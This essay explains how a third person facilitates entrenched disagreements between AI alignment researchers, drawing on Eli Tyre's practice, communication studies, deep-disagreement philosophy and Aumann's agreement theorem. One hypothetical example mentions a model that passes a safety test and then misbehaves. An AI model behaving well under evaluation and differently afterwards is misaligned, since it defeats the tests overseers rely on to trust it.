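# Facilitating intractable disagreements between researchers: the skills involved and why they are hard

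## What does a facilitator of research disagreements do?

A facilitator of research disagreements is a third person who steers a conversation between two researchers and helps each understand what the other thinks and why. The facilitator does not rule on who is right. Researchers turn to one when a disagreement has become intractable, meaning that they have tried in good faith, usually more than once, to talk it through, and each still finds the other's position baffling.

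The practice developed among people who work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Most writing about facilitating disagreements among these people comes from one practitioner, Eli Tyre, and people who have worked with him. It mostly describes experience and includes very little measurement.

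### The disagreements

For example, two researchers may disagree about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. One expects somebody to find an algorithm, unlike current ones, that can do scientific reasoning at a human level without enormous computing power, so the world may look fairly ordinary until shortly before AI transforms it. The other expects weaker systems to remake much of the economy first, and thinks that a theory that predicts strange events at the end ought to predict a few along the way. The first researcher will want to work out the theory of safe AI in advance, since there may be little time to learn from mistakes, while the second can plan to study each generation of systems and adjust.

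Differences of this kind affect what people fund. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering of the field's leaders estimated the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power over its future before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Those who expected AI capable of automating nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Researchers are also unsure where the disagreements lie. CaML's *community polls on alignment controversies ii* put questions to a panel of 15 alignment researchers and to the readers of a forum, because its organisers had met very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands.

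Talking for longer does not reliably help. In *hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value to me*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) roughly counted the hours he had spent trying to converge with people who held very different views, including time spent reading and writing blog posts. He estimated about 100 hours for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, with a range of 50 to 200, and roughly another 105 in total for four staff members at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. These efforts, which included facilitated discussion, produced little convergence, and he stopped thinking they were worth the time. Soares's explanation is that established thinkers in the field already agree about most things that anyone can test easily, so what remains is a deep difference in how they see the world.

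### Tyre, CFAR and MIRI

Tyre began by offering his help to people around two organisations, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). MIRI's researchers were looking for a basic theory of intelligent agents, which they thought people might need before they could build advanced AI safely. CFAR ran workshops on reasoning and judgement, and many of the people who attended already worked on existential risk. CFAR and MIRI also ran workshops together for programmers. CFAR's instructors taught double crux, a method in which two people look for a single belief on which both of their positions depend.

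Tyre says he taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR. The entry *Double Crux* in CFAR's handbook names him as the main developer of "Finding Cruxes", a preparatory class on how to examine the structure of one's own beliefs. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* grant report lists $30,000 for him to carry out a range of projects and hire people to help. Its first example of his work is facilitating conversations between leading people in AI alignment. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, relied partly on good reports he had heard of one such conversation, between the researchers Eric Drexler and Scott Garrabrant. Habryka disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee at the time, and he has often asked Tyre to facilitate. So the people who vouch for the practice mostly know the practitioner well, though this doesn't make Habryka's judgement wrong.

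The grant prompted a reader of an online forum to ask whether anything explained what "facilitating conversations" involves. Not really, Tyre answered, and he wrote a short description on the spot. In one sentence, he was trying to help the participants actually understand each other. He thought that most people underestimate how hard this is, and that the underestimate is a large part of the problem. He then listed seven activities:

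- following each participant's state of mind and what is at stake for them
- noticing when the two are talking past each other, and getting them to paraphrase or to make their claims more specific
- identifying double cruxes
- helping the participants see where the conversation has got to and how it bears on their larger question
- keeping track of conversational threads and of promising lines to take
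- drawing out objections that a person feels but cannot yet put into words
- translating arguments between the two people's conceptual vocabularies

He estimated that the list involved about 50 to 70 sub-skills that he knew of at the time. He gave the number without naming them, so it is best taken as a practitioner's sense of how much there is to learn.

Double crux is only one of the seven items, but Tyre estimated in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that techniques related to it made up about 60 per cent of his repertoire. The rest includes techniques from other sources, such as Nonviolent Communication, a method for talking through conflicts. He also said there that he wanted deep methods, perhaps ones that only highly trained specialists could use, to widen the range of disagreements that people working on existential risk can resolve at all. He was less interested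 in simple tools that any intelligent person could pick up.

According to Tyre, a third person helps even when the two researchers are able and willing to talk, because the subject fills their working memory, as it should. Someone who is trying to follow an unfamiliar argument and put a reply into words has little attention left for noticing that the conversation drifted off the question ten minutes ago. Anna Salamon, CFAR's executive director in 2019 and a frequent user of his services, has described a similar benefit. She can do many of these things herself, but trusting Tyre to do some of them gives her more room to think about the other person's view.

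### One engagement from start to finish

Nearly all the conversations Tyre has facilitated are confidential, and he had no recording to show when he made his offer public. But he described the procedure and a few anonymised cases. In one, two researchers work in related fields but within different frameworks, and despite trying, neither can see how the other's claims are even plausible.

Suppose those two write to Tyre. Both must be willing to have a third person present. They first describe the trouble on a call of about half an hour, and at the end he tells them whether he thinks he can help. If he thinks he can't, he may refer them to someone else. He tries to keep track of who is better than he is at which parts of the work, and with the parties' agreement he sometimes brings one of those people in as a second facilitator.

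Next he prefers to meet each researcher alone, up to a week before the joint session, to absorb their perspective and start preparing. If neither researcher can follow the other, a facilitator who first hears both views in the joint session will probably be lost too.

Then the three of them meet, in person or by video. Tyre follows the conversation and suggests moves, such as having one person restate the other's point or returning to a question they dropped. He may also propose an overall framework for the conversation. In a comment under *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, his short guide to the method, he wrote that he usually prefers to set aside at least four hours for real disagreements, and that most of this time goes to things other than finding cruxes. Some of it goes to psychological difficulties, as people become upset or defensive, or feel that they have to stand up for something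 important. The rest goes to the slow work of understanding what one person is saying well enough to restate it in the other's terms. Tyre concedes that busy people are more willing to set aside four hours once they have seen such a session work.

The facilitator tells people in advance that they can dismiss him at any point if they don't find his suggestions useful, and carry on without him. He says Salamon does this moderately often. She still recommends him, which suggests that dismissal is a routine part of the arrangement and not very embarrassing for anyone.

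He charged nothing, but he got to practice on real disagreements. Each time he met an obstacle he could not get past, he could go away and try to devise a method for it. So he is most attracted to the cases he does not yet know how to handle, though he warns that he is also least likely to be useful in those.

He says he has helped most in a different kind of case, one that involves two people. He is open to larger groups, such as a deadlocked committee, but has much less practice with them. There is some reason to expect the two to fail on their own, either because they have already tried and made little progress or because at least one of them can predict that the conversation will be difficult or heated. They also respect each other enough, or have enough at stake, for the attempt to seem worth the hours. These conditions exclude easy disagreements, which need no facilitator, and disagreements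 in which one party has written the other off and has nothing to lose by walking away.

### Moderators, arbiters, mediators and teachers

When Tyre posted his description in 2019, a reader replied that "mediating" might convey the idea better, and Tyre sometimes uses that word himself. Several familiar roles involve a third person in a disagreement between two others, but the roles differ in what that person may decide and what counts as having done the job.

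| Role | What the third person may decide | When the job has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Which conversational move to suggest next; the parties may refuse it | Each party sees why the other's view is plausible |
| Debate moderator | Who speaks, on which question and for how long | The audience has heard both cases properly |
| Arbiter | Who is right, or what will happen | The parties have a ruling |
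| Mediator in a negotiation | How the talks proceed, but not the terms | The parties accept a settlement |
| Teacher | What the pupils should learn | The pupils have learnt it |

A facilitator is most easily confused with a moderator. Soares moderated a series of Discord conversations between the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which appeared as transcripts with running summaries by Ngo and Soares. Yudkowsky was Soares's colleague at MIRI, which need not matter much when readers can check the transcript. It would matter more if both parties had to trust Soares to restate their views in private. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who recommends Tyre, singles out trust in the facilitator as very important.

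A moderator can also take over much of a facilitator's work. In *Better debates*, the blogger tsvibt complains that debaters talk past each other and waste effort on claims that would change nobody's mind, and suggests doing away with sides, fixed speaking times and votes for a winner. Some helpers would check facts and map the argument on a screen. Others would ask for paraphrases, point out words the speakers use differently, and bring back dropped threads. The second group's duties overlap heavily with Tyre's list. tsvibt admits that the proposal is armchair speculation, and it still assumes an audience, though the debaters would no longer be trying to win it over.

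An arbiter has power over the outcome, and so do some people who call themselves facilitators. The executive coach Batista (2026) wrote *How to Facilitate a Conflict on Your Team* for leaders with managerial authority over both people in the conflict, and warns that they will need a different approach with their peers. A manager can settle the matter if the talking fails, and both employees know this, so each has a reason to aim their arguments at the manager. A facilitator of researchers cannot settle the matter for them, or even oblige them to stay in the room. Salamon most values a habit of Tyre's that is close to the opposite of arbitration. Tyre attends to what people actually say, without guessing beforehand which of them is mature or right, or which to side with in secret.

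Mediators, like facilitators, have no power to impose an answer, but they look for a solution that both sides can accept. The description of the Metta Center's *Mediation Services*, an ordinary service for families, neighbours and workplaces, includes "co-creating solutions that meet the needs of all". Two researchers at separate institutions often need no joint solution, since each can go back to their own programme. A compromise would not help them much either. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other at 90, splitting the difference gives neither a reason to believe the number in the middle. Some of Tyre's cases are closer to mediation. In one, a man thinks a colleague should abandon the project she has spent a year on and is about to launch, because he believes it does more harm than good. Even if she understands his reasons, she still has to decide whether to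 launch it.

Tyre also teaches double crux, and when he does, he decides what the exercise is and whether someone has done it properly. When he facilitates a conversation, the participants have that authority. If he restates a researcher's argument and the researcher says he has it wrong, he accepts that and tries again.

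## Why do able researchers fail to understand each other?

In most conversations, neither person restates the other's argument, so both can leave satisfied even when one has misunderstood the other.

### Both people think it went well

In *Double Illusion of Transparency*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls telling an online chat channel in December 2002 that all useful thinking is a disguised form of Bayesian inference, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence. One man didn't follow, which surprised Yudkowsky because the man had been repeating his phrase that Bayes was "the secret of the universe". Yudkowsky explained the prerequisites in private, but the man didn't follow those either. Yudkowsky eventually went back to Bayes's theorem itself and found that the man couldn't use it to work out how likely a yellow fruit is to be a banana. He kept confusing this with how likely a banana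 is to be yellow.

The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose 10 per cent of the fruit in a shop are bananas, and 90 per cent of the bananas and 20 per cent of the other fruit are yellow. The probability that a banana is yellow is then 0.9, but the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana is only (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

Yudkowsky had assumed that his words conveyed his meaning. When the man repeated them in a slightly different order, Yudkowsky had also assumed that the man meant what Yudkowsky would have meant by them. The man presumably thought he had understood. In a double illusion of transparency, the speaker and the listener both wrongly think that the listener understood.

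Psychologists had already measured the speaker's half of the error, which is to overestimate how much gets across to the listener. Newton (1990), in *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs for a listener to identify. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but listeners recognised about 3 per cent. Tappers hear the melody in their heads and find it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The illusion of transparency*, found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. They proposed that people start from their own experience and don't adjust enough for other people's lack of it.

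Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested how well speakers judge whether they have been understood. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, 40 pairs of people, mostly undergraduates, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun". The speaker tried to convey one meaning by voice alone, and the listener guessed which. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 61 per cent. The gap is much smaller than in the tapping study, but these speakers knew every sentence was ambiguous. Listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a speaker could have learned very little from a confident nod.

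Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, tested how well both speakers and listeners could judge whether a message had been understood. They sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back and gave them phrases such as "What have you been up to?", which could be, for instance, a friendly question or a hint that the other person had been unfaithful. Each phrase had four possible meanings, so guessing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. Listeners chose the right meaning 44 per cent of the time but thought they had done so 85 per cent of the time, while speakers put the listeners' success at 70 per cent. In 61 per cent of the rounds both people believed that the message had got through, and they were wrong in about half of those, or nearly three in ten of all rounds.

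Unlike researchers in conversation, these listeners could not ask questions. Lau and colleagues accept that their results apply only tentatively to conversation, since people who can reply to each other often catch their mistakes. But they cite a hospital study by Chang and colleagues, in which junior doctors handed over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60 per cent of the patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the piece of information the outgoing doctor considered most important, yet the doctors rated the handovers highly. Similarly, Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners could identify them.

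A reply can mislead. Lau and colleagues describe a man named Y. Bassok who was booking a ticket by telephone. When the agent asked for his first initial, he said "Y", which she heard as "why", so she explained why she needed it. He cleared that up and spelled out his surname. She said OK, but the ticket came made out to Y. Bass, apparently because she had heard the final "O-K" as "okay".

Sharing a vocabulary may make two researchers in the same field too confident that they understand each other. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) gives some reason to think so. Italians who knew neither Spanish nor Chinese listened to recordings with a written translation of every sentence, so they had to guess only the speaker's intention. They overestimated their success by 40 percentage points with Spanish and by 28 with a Chinese dialect. They understood the Spanish speakers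 better, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Native Spanish speakers who heard the same Spanish recordings overestimated by 48 points. These results are about languages, and the numbers shouldn't be applied to research. Still, two alignment researchers who both say "agent" and "goal" all day may see less reason to check what the other means than a biologist talking to an economist, even where their concepts differ.

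### Missing steps

Yudkowsky's listener was missing something several steps before the point they were discussing. Inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. A speaker who took those steps ten years ago may no longer notice that they are steps. If a listener has a 90 per cent chance of following each step of a ten-step argument, independently of the others, the chance of following all ten is about 35 per cent.

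Listeners find it hard to tell a missing step from a bad argument. The claim seems unsupported, so the listener objects. The speaker dealt with that objection long ago, and starts to wonder how carefully the listener has thought about the subject. Yudkowsky came to believe that this was why nobody had taken up his ideas about AI, and that he would have to start by explaining the foundations he had worked out before he ever thought about AI. So he wrote an introduction to Bayes's theorem that he meant even schoolchildren to understand, but he reports that they didn't.

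A listener can also follow each step of an argument and still reject the conclusion. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post had taken a group of gifted 13-year-olds through Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that some infinite sets are larger than others. They seemed to follow him until the end, when they protested that infinity is infinity. They trusted what they already believed about infinity more than a proof they had just seen. *Analyzing disagreements*, a page about AI safety disputes on Issa Rice's personal wiki, credits Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, with the related point that arguing for one part of a worldview often fails because the other person lacks the surrounding parts that make sense of it.

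The evidence for inferential distance comes mostly from people who have tried to explain things and failed, and they have a reason to favor that explanation. One commenter, Silas, objected that when someone says an idea would take too long to explain, it is usually because they don't really understand it themselves. Another added that the idea may be nonsense. Two researchers can easily apply these explanations unfairly, each blaming the other's confusion on inferential distance and their own on the other's bad argument. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to go back through the steps of the argument and see whether the speaker can supply the missing one, which can take hours.

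### Arguing and steering at once

Tyre argues for having a third person in the room because the subject under discussion fills up working memory. Keysar and Henly's second experiment offers some support. They told 37 other people what each speaker had been trying to convey, played them the recordings, and asked how often the listeners had understood. These overhearers estimated 56 per cent, slightly below the true figure of 61 per cent, while the speakers had estimated 72 per cent. Keysar gave two explanations for the speakers' overestimate. Speaking takes effort, which leaves less attention for judging how well it went, and speakers give too much credit to the pauses and stresses they know they put in.

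The experiment does not separate the two explanations. If effort is an important cause, the problem should be worse for a researcher who is inventing a defence of a theory than for a student reading one sentence aloud, but this is an inference. The overhearers also had an easier task than a facilitator, because the experimenters had told them what the speaker meant, while a facilitator has to find this out from the researchers. The overhearers were about right on average, but this does not show that they noticed which particular sentences failed.

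### Reputation, funding and an audience

Sometimes a researcher has something to lose by understanding the other side. Suppose she has built a group around one theory of how AI will develop, raised money for it, and persuaded younger people to join. If the rival theory starts to look plausible, she may have to tell her funders and the people she recruited. Better turn-taking would leave her incentives, including her salary, unchanged. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre wrote that incentives strongly shape what people believe, which makes him less optimistic about conversational tools than he would otherwise be.

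She need not be insincere. Rice's page quotes Yudkowsky's list of what he would expect to find behind a disagreement that outlasts the first exchange. The list includes emotional commitment to a particular outcome, fear that someone will prove a past mistake, and self-deception for the sake of pride. It also includes more respectable causes, such as patterns that a person has learnt to recognise from experience but cannot easily put into words. A researcher asked for her reasons is unlikely to give any of these. The essay *limits to legibility* explains this by supposing that one process in the mind reaches conclusions and another produces justifications for them. If an opponent refutes the justification, the conclusion stays largely unchanged, and the opponent may well suspect bad faith.

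An audience adds to the pressure, particularly on people who have already taken a position. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people to write down their thoughts on controversial political questions, and told some of them that they would have to justify their views to another person. Of those told this, people who had already committed to a view mostly defended it in what they wrote, while people who had not committed, and did not know what the other person believed, weighed the issue more carefully from several sides.

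Well-known alignment researchers have nearly always committed themselves to their views on public forums over several years. Asking "what do you mean by that?" is easy in private, but in front of several thousand readers, some of them funders and future colleagues, it can look like ignorance or the start of a retreat. Tyre's conversations are confidential, which at least removes the readers, but the researchers' salaries and reputations are still at stake.

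### Are some disagreements beyond argument?

More time, more privacy or a good third person could ease all of these troubles, but the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that some disagreements would survive even then. He started from cases where argument works. Two people who disagree about when a train leaves share many beliefs, including that the timetable settles the matter. Giving reasons is useful because they already agree on what counts as a reason. Fogelin held that argument becomes impossible to the extent that this shared background is missing.

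Robert Fogelin called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between framework propositions, an idea he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein. These are commitments that support much of what a person thinks and that the person does not normally test. In one of his examples, abortion, the two sides may agree about the biology and that killing an innocent person is wrong, but still disagree about whether a foetus has the moral standing of a person. For some people, the belief that it does is part of a religious view of life. Both sides can be consistent, well informed and free of prejudice, so pointing out errors does not resolve the disagreement. Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure will settle such a dispute, although people may still persuade each other by other means.

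Andrew Lugg replied to Fogelin a year later, in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, that people often reach common ground by arguing, so its absence at the start does not show that argument is hopeless. They can go back to questions on which they agree, investigate together, and develop common standards as they go. Richard Feldman's *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005) questioned what counts as settling a dispute. If the arguments on both sides are inconclusive, the rational response may be for both people to suspend judgement, and argument can bring them to see this. Feldman's answer is less helpful to someone who has to decide this year which research to fund. Lugg's is more useful to a facilitator, but it shows only that common ground can grow, and Fogelin could reply that it sometimes doesn't.

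Tyre holds a similar view to Lugg. He says disagreements rarely come down to fundamental values, and when people think theirs has, he suspects another line of conversation would have got further. In his experience, even values often behave like beliefs, in that the person could in principle observe something that would change their mind. Similarly, he thinks one can investigate an intuition that a person cannot explain by putting many examples to them, varying the details, and working out from the answers what the intuition responds to. He allows for exceptions in both cases.

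There are two problems with taking this as evidence against Fogelin. First, Tyre's cases are a selected group. The people who come to him respect each other or have a lot at stake, and many already share the aim of preventing a catastrophe, while Fogelin was writing about political opponents who may share much less. Second, if every apparent clash of values is a sign that somebody pursued the wrong line of discussion, it is hard to say what conversation would show that Tyre was mistaken.

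Researchers can also disagree deeply when they share the same values. Two alignment researchers may both want humanity to survive and both accept probability theory, yet disagree about how far to trust a long theoretical argument that no experiment has checked. One thinks the argument is all there is to go on, and the other thinks such arguments have usually been wrong. This looks more like Fogelin's problem than a quarrel over values does, because it concerns what should count as a reason. They can make progress by looking at how such arguments have done in the past, but they may then disagree about which past cases are similar.

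### Evidence that comes too late

In most sciences, researchers who disagree can wait for results. Climate scientists in the 1980s were also arguing about a future danger, but each year's temperatures gave them a partial test. Researchers cannot settle a disagreement about a catastrophe that kills everyone, or permanently removes humans from power, by waiting to see whether it happens.

A disagreement can persist because the available evidence doesn't favour either view. By Bayes's theorem, a person's odds after an observation equal their odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose two researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 and 90 per cent, which are odds of 1 to 19 and 9 to 1. An observation that is 19 times as likely if catastrophe is coming would raise the first researcher's estimate to 50 per cent.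 But if everything they observe until shortly before a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not one is coming, the multiplier is 1, and neither researcher would have reason to change their estimate, even after twenty years.

Yudkowsky's dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI could improve so suddenly that one project overtakes the rest of the world has roughly this form. According to a tentative summary on Rice's page, Hanson thinks that convincing evidence for such a jump could come only once AI systems control a substantial part of the economy, and Yudkowsky expects the world to have ended by then. So if Yudkowsky is right, Hanson will never get the evidence that would convince him. Yudkowsky could eventually find out if he is wrong, but perhaps only after many years.

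Some evidence does arrive earlier, but the two sides may disagree about what it supports. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learnt to play Go far better than any human by playing against itself. Rice records that Yudkowsky took it as support for sudden jumps, since a single project had quickly surpassed everyone else with a fairly simple and general method. Christiano, who expects more gradual change, counted it as evidence for his own view, because Go has little economic value and so nobody had previously had much reason to put serious effort into it. The engineering impressed him more than any new insight. They also disagree about the gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky sees a small change to a brain that made an enormous difference. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence before, so we can infer little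 from the speed of the change about a field in which people are deliberately working towards it.

Each man's reading makes sense given his other beliefs, so the observation does little to settle their disagreement. It might do more if both had written down beforehand what they expected to see, though someone who expects few warning signs has little to write down.

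## Is the aim to understand each other or to agree?

Two people understand each other when each can see how the other's beliefs lead to the other's conclusion. They agree when they give the same answer to the question in dispute, which can happen without understanding, just as understanding can happen without agreement. For example, a facilitator could help Yudkowsky and Christiano each see why the other thinks AlphaGo Zero supports his own view, and they could still disagree about how suddenly AI will improve.

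### Four combinations

In the best case, the researchers both understand each other and agree. Suppose one researcher trusts a safety test, but his colleague doubts it because she has seen a model pass it and then misbehave. She shows him the records, he follows her reasoning, and he stops relying on the test.

People can also understand each other and still disagree, which the entry *Double Crux* in CFAR's handbook treats as a success. For example, two people arguing about school uniforms have used the method successfully if they agree that schools should have uniforms when uniforms prevent bullying, and not otherwise. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but each knows what finding would change the other's mind. Forecasters who discussed AI risk for weeks and stayed far apart seem to have ended up in roughly this position.

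Agreement without understanding is harder to notice, and people don't ask a facilitator for help with a disagreement they don't know they have. The same entry retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. His analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he discovered that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

A commenter named David Friedman, writing on the economics site Econlib (2011), described a conversation that led to neither understanding nor agreement. In 1964 a friendly stranger asked him how he could possibly support Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. On one issue after another, Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and could not immediately answer. At the end the stranger asked, rather tentatively, whether Friedman was defending these positions as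 a joke. The stranger apparently found it easier to believe that Friedman was joking than that somebody could argue well for a conclusion he thought was obviously wrong.

### What Tyre hopes for

Tyre says he aims for the moment when something the other person was saying that seemed absurd or confused "clicks into place". The view should then seem a natural way to think about the situation, which is more than seeming reasonable. People often call a view reasonable because they respect the person who holds it. To find it natural, they have to look at the question from that person's position for a while and notice how naturally the conclusion follows from there.

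He has also described a more ambitious aim, which is to substantively and permanently change how one or both people approach the topic. He often falls short of this. When one conversation left the participants with some new thoughts and clarifications, he called that good but far below what he usually aims for.

These two hopes can conflict. Two researchers might each come to find the other's view natural but keep the same opinions and plans. That meets his criterion for understanding but perhaps not his hope for a lasting change. The change need not be agreement. A researcher might keep her forecast but start checking each new result against the rival theory as well as her own.

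The conflict between these aims matters most when one person fully understands the other and still disagrees. A facilitator who wants understanding can stop there, but one who wants a lasting change has a reason to keep going. The participant may then reasonably feel that the facilitator is trying to persuade them. Salamon values Tyre for not secretly taking sides, and that would be harder to believe of a facilitator who seemed disappointed whenever nobody changed their mind.

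### How to check that someone has understood

The simplest way to check understanding is to paraphrase the other person's view and ask whether they accept the paraphrase. If one researcher says "you think there will be no warning", the other may answer that there will be plenty of warning but no agreement about what it means. This misunderstanding would have stayed hidden if the first researcher had just nodded.

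But the person judging the paraphrase can be wrong too, as Yudkowsky was about the man who repeated his phrase about Bayes. A tired or polite speaker may accept a restatement that is only roughly right. Even an accurate paraphrase covers only what the speaker has already said, so it doesn't show whether the listener could apply the view to a new case.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder test in the Econlib post on which Friedman was commenting. Paul Krugman, another economist, had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed a way to measure this. He would join a chat room with five liberals who have doctorates in social science, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and they would compare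 how many voters each had fooled. Caplan called this an Ideological Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Voters guessing at random would pick the impostor about one time in six.

The impostor does not know the questions in advance, so a memorised summary probably won't be enough for the full hour. But another commenter objected that someone can parrot an argument without understanding its premises on their own terms, and a good mimic might well pass.

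An ideological Turing test can also fail people who understand the other side's arguments. In *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan admitted that questions about current events would give him away, because he doesn't follow the news. He also thought he could construct the other side's arguments but would probably be bad at imitating its political moods. Neither weakness has much to do with whether he understands the arguments.

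The choice of judges can also affect how hard the test is. Caplan wanted judges who hold the view being imitated. Multicore's wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, *Ideological Turing Tests*, instead refers to "outside observers". That could make the test much easier, since outsiders may share the impostor's misconceptions. One of Caplan's commenters suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives.

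Two alignment researchers could rarely run the full test, because there may not be five other people who hold exactly the view in question, and the judges would probably recognise everyone's style. In a simpler version, each researcher would write down how the other would answer a question they have never discussed, and the other would mark the answer. This takes more than paraphrasing because there are no words to copy, but someone could do well at it and still find the view bizarre.

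Caplan also thought that a position is less likely to be true if people who can explain it correctly still reject it, and more likely to be true if learning to explain it almost automatically leads to accepting it. He allowed that this inference works badly for highly idiosyncratic views, which would include many theories in AI alignment. Selection is also a problem, because the people who learn to explain a position well are often those who were already drawn to it, and they would tend to agree with it even if it were false.

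### Aumann's agreement theorem

A famous mathematical result seems to imply that any honest conversation should end in agreement. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is a person's probability before receiving any private information, and a posterior is their probability after taking that information into account. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If two people tell each other their probabilities and trust each other, those probabilities are common knowledge.

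The proof starts with the set of possibilities that remain open given only what is common knowledge. Ann's private information divides this set into groups, one for each thing she might have learnt. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the event is q₁, it must be q₁ in every group, so the average over all the groups is also q₁. The same reasoning applied to Ben's groups gives q₂. With a shared prior, the event has only one probability over the whole set, so q₁ = q₂.

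Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann showed this with four equally likely states, which we can picture as cards numbered 1 to 4. Ann and Ben want to know whether a card drawn at random is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), while Ben learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, yet they disagree. Their numbers are not common knowledge, because Ben thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Ann would not know Ben's number.

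If they talk, they end up with the same probability. Ben announces 1/3, which makes it public that the card isn't the 4. If Ann had seen a high card, she would now know it was the 3, and her probability would drop to zero. She announces 1/2 again, so Ben rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 too.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior can use such an exchange to get within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order 1/(δε²). For a gap of at most 0.1 with 90 per cent probability, that expression equals 1,000, but this is only a rough scale because the bound leaves out a constant factor. The bound does not depend on how much each person knows.

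None of this gives two researchers a procedure to follow. Ben could interpret Ann's "1/2" only because he knew exactly what she might have learnt and what she would have said in each case. A researcher who hears a colleague say "90 per cent" does not know these things. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies several further assumptions in Aumann's proof, including common knowledge that both people update their probabilities in the prescribed way. He argues that people can disagree when these assumptions are weakened in natural ways.

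The calculations are also too long for anyone to carry out. Aaronson devised a method for people with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With the values above, the exponent is about a billion, and he calls the method "still not practical". Later work has relaxed some of the requirements. The protocols in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) need much less computation and make no assumptions about the underlying probabilities. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) limits how far apart two people's probabilities can be when common knowledge is only approximate. But to apply any of these results, a researcher would still have to turn the argument into an estimate of some well-defined quantity.

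Aaronson gives an example of how strange such a conversation would be. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90. She might hope that he will go up to 10 or 15 out of respect for her judgement. If they met the theorem's conditions, she should expect his new estimate to be 90 on average.

The common prior is the most disputed assumption. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other do disagree heartily, but he thought this was inconclusive evidence against Harsanyi, since each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. Aaronson asks what made the two priors differ. Any cause one names, such as a different teacher, is an experience that came after some earlier, shared starting point.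 If one goes back far enough, only genes are left, and it's hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion because of the genes they happened to get.

A facilitator can still use the theorem to diagnose a disagreement. If two honest researchers know each other's estimates and continue to disagree, one of the theorem's assumptions must not hold for them. The facilitator can ask whether one researcher has evidence the other hasn't heard, and whether each privately thinks the other reasons badly about the subject.

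### Two coins

Even perfect agreement can leave a question unanswered. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and look only at their own, and someone asks them how likely it is that the coins match. Whatever each has seen, the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so both say 50 per cent. They meet all of Aumann's conditions and agree immediately. Repeating their estimates would teach them nothing, since each would say 50 per cent whether they had seen heads or tails. But if one says "I saw heads" and the other says "I saw tails", both know that the coins don't match.

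In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet studied when two people can have common knowledge that they assign the same probability to an event. Their condition requires a situation where it is common knowledge that the two cannot tell whether the event occurred, and the coins provide one. Aaronson says his results concern only whether people agree with each other. He points out that two people who ignored all their evidence and said 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the estimate people agree on is also approximately correct.

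A probability also may not show how much evidence supports it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). One head in one toss gives 2/3, and so do three heads in four tosses. Someone who hears only "two thirds" can't tell which evidence the other person has, or how far to adjust their own estimate.

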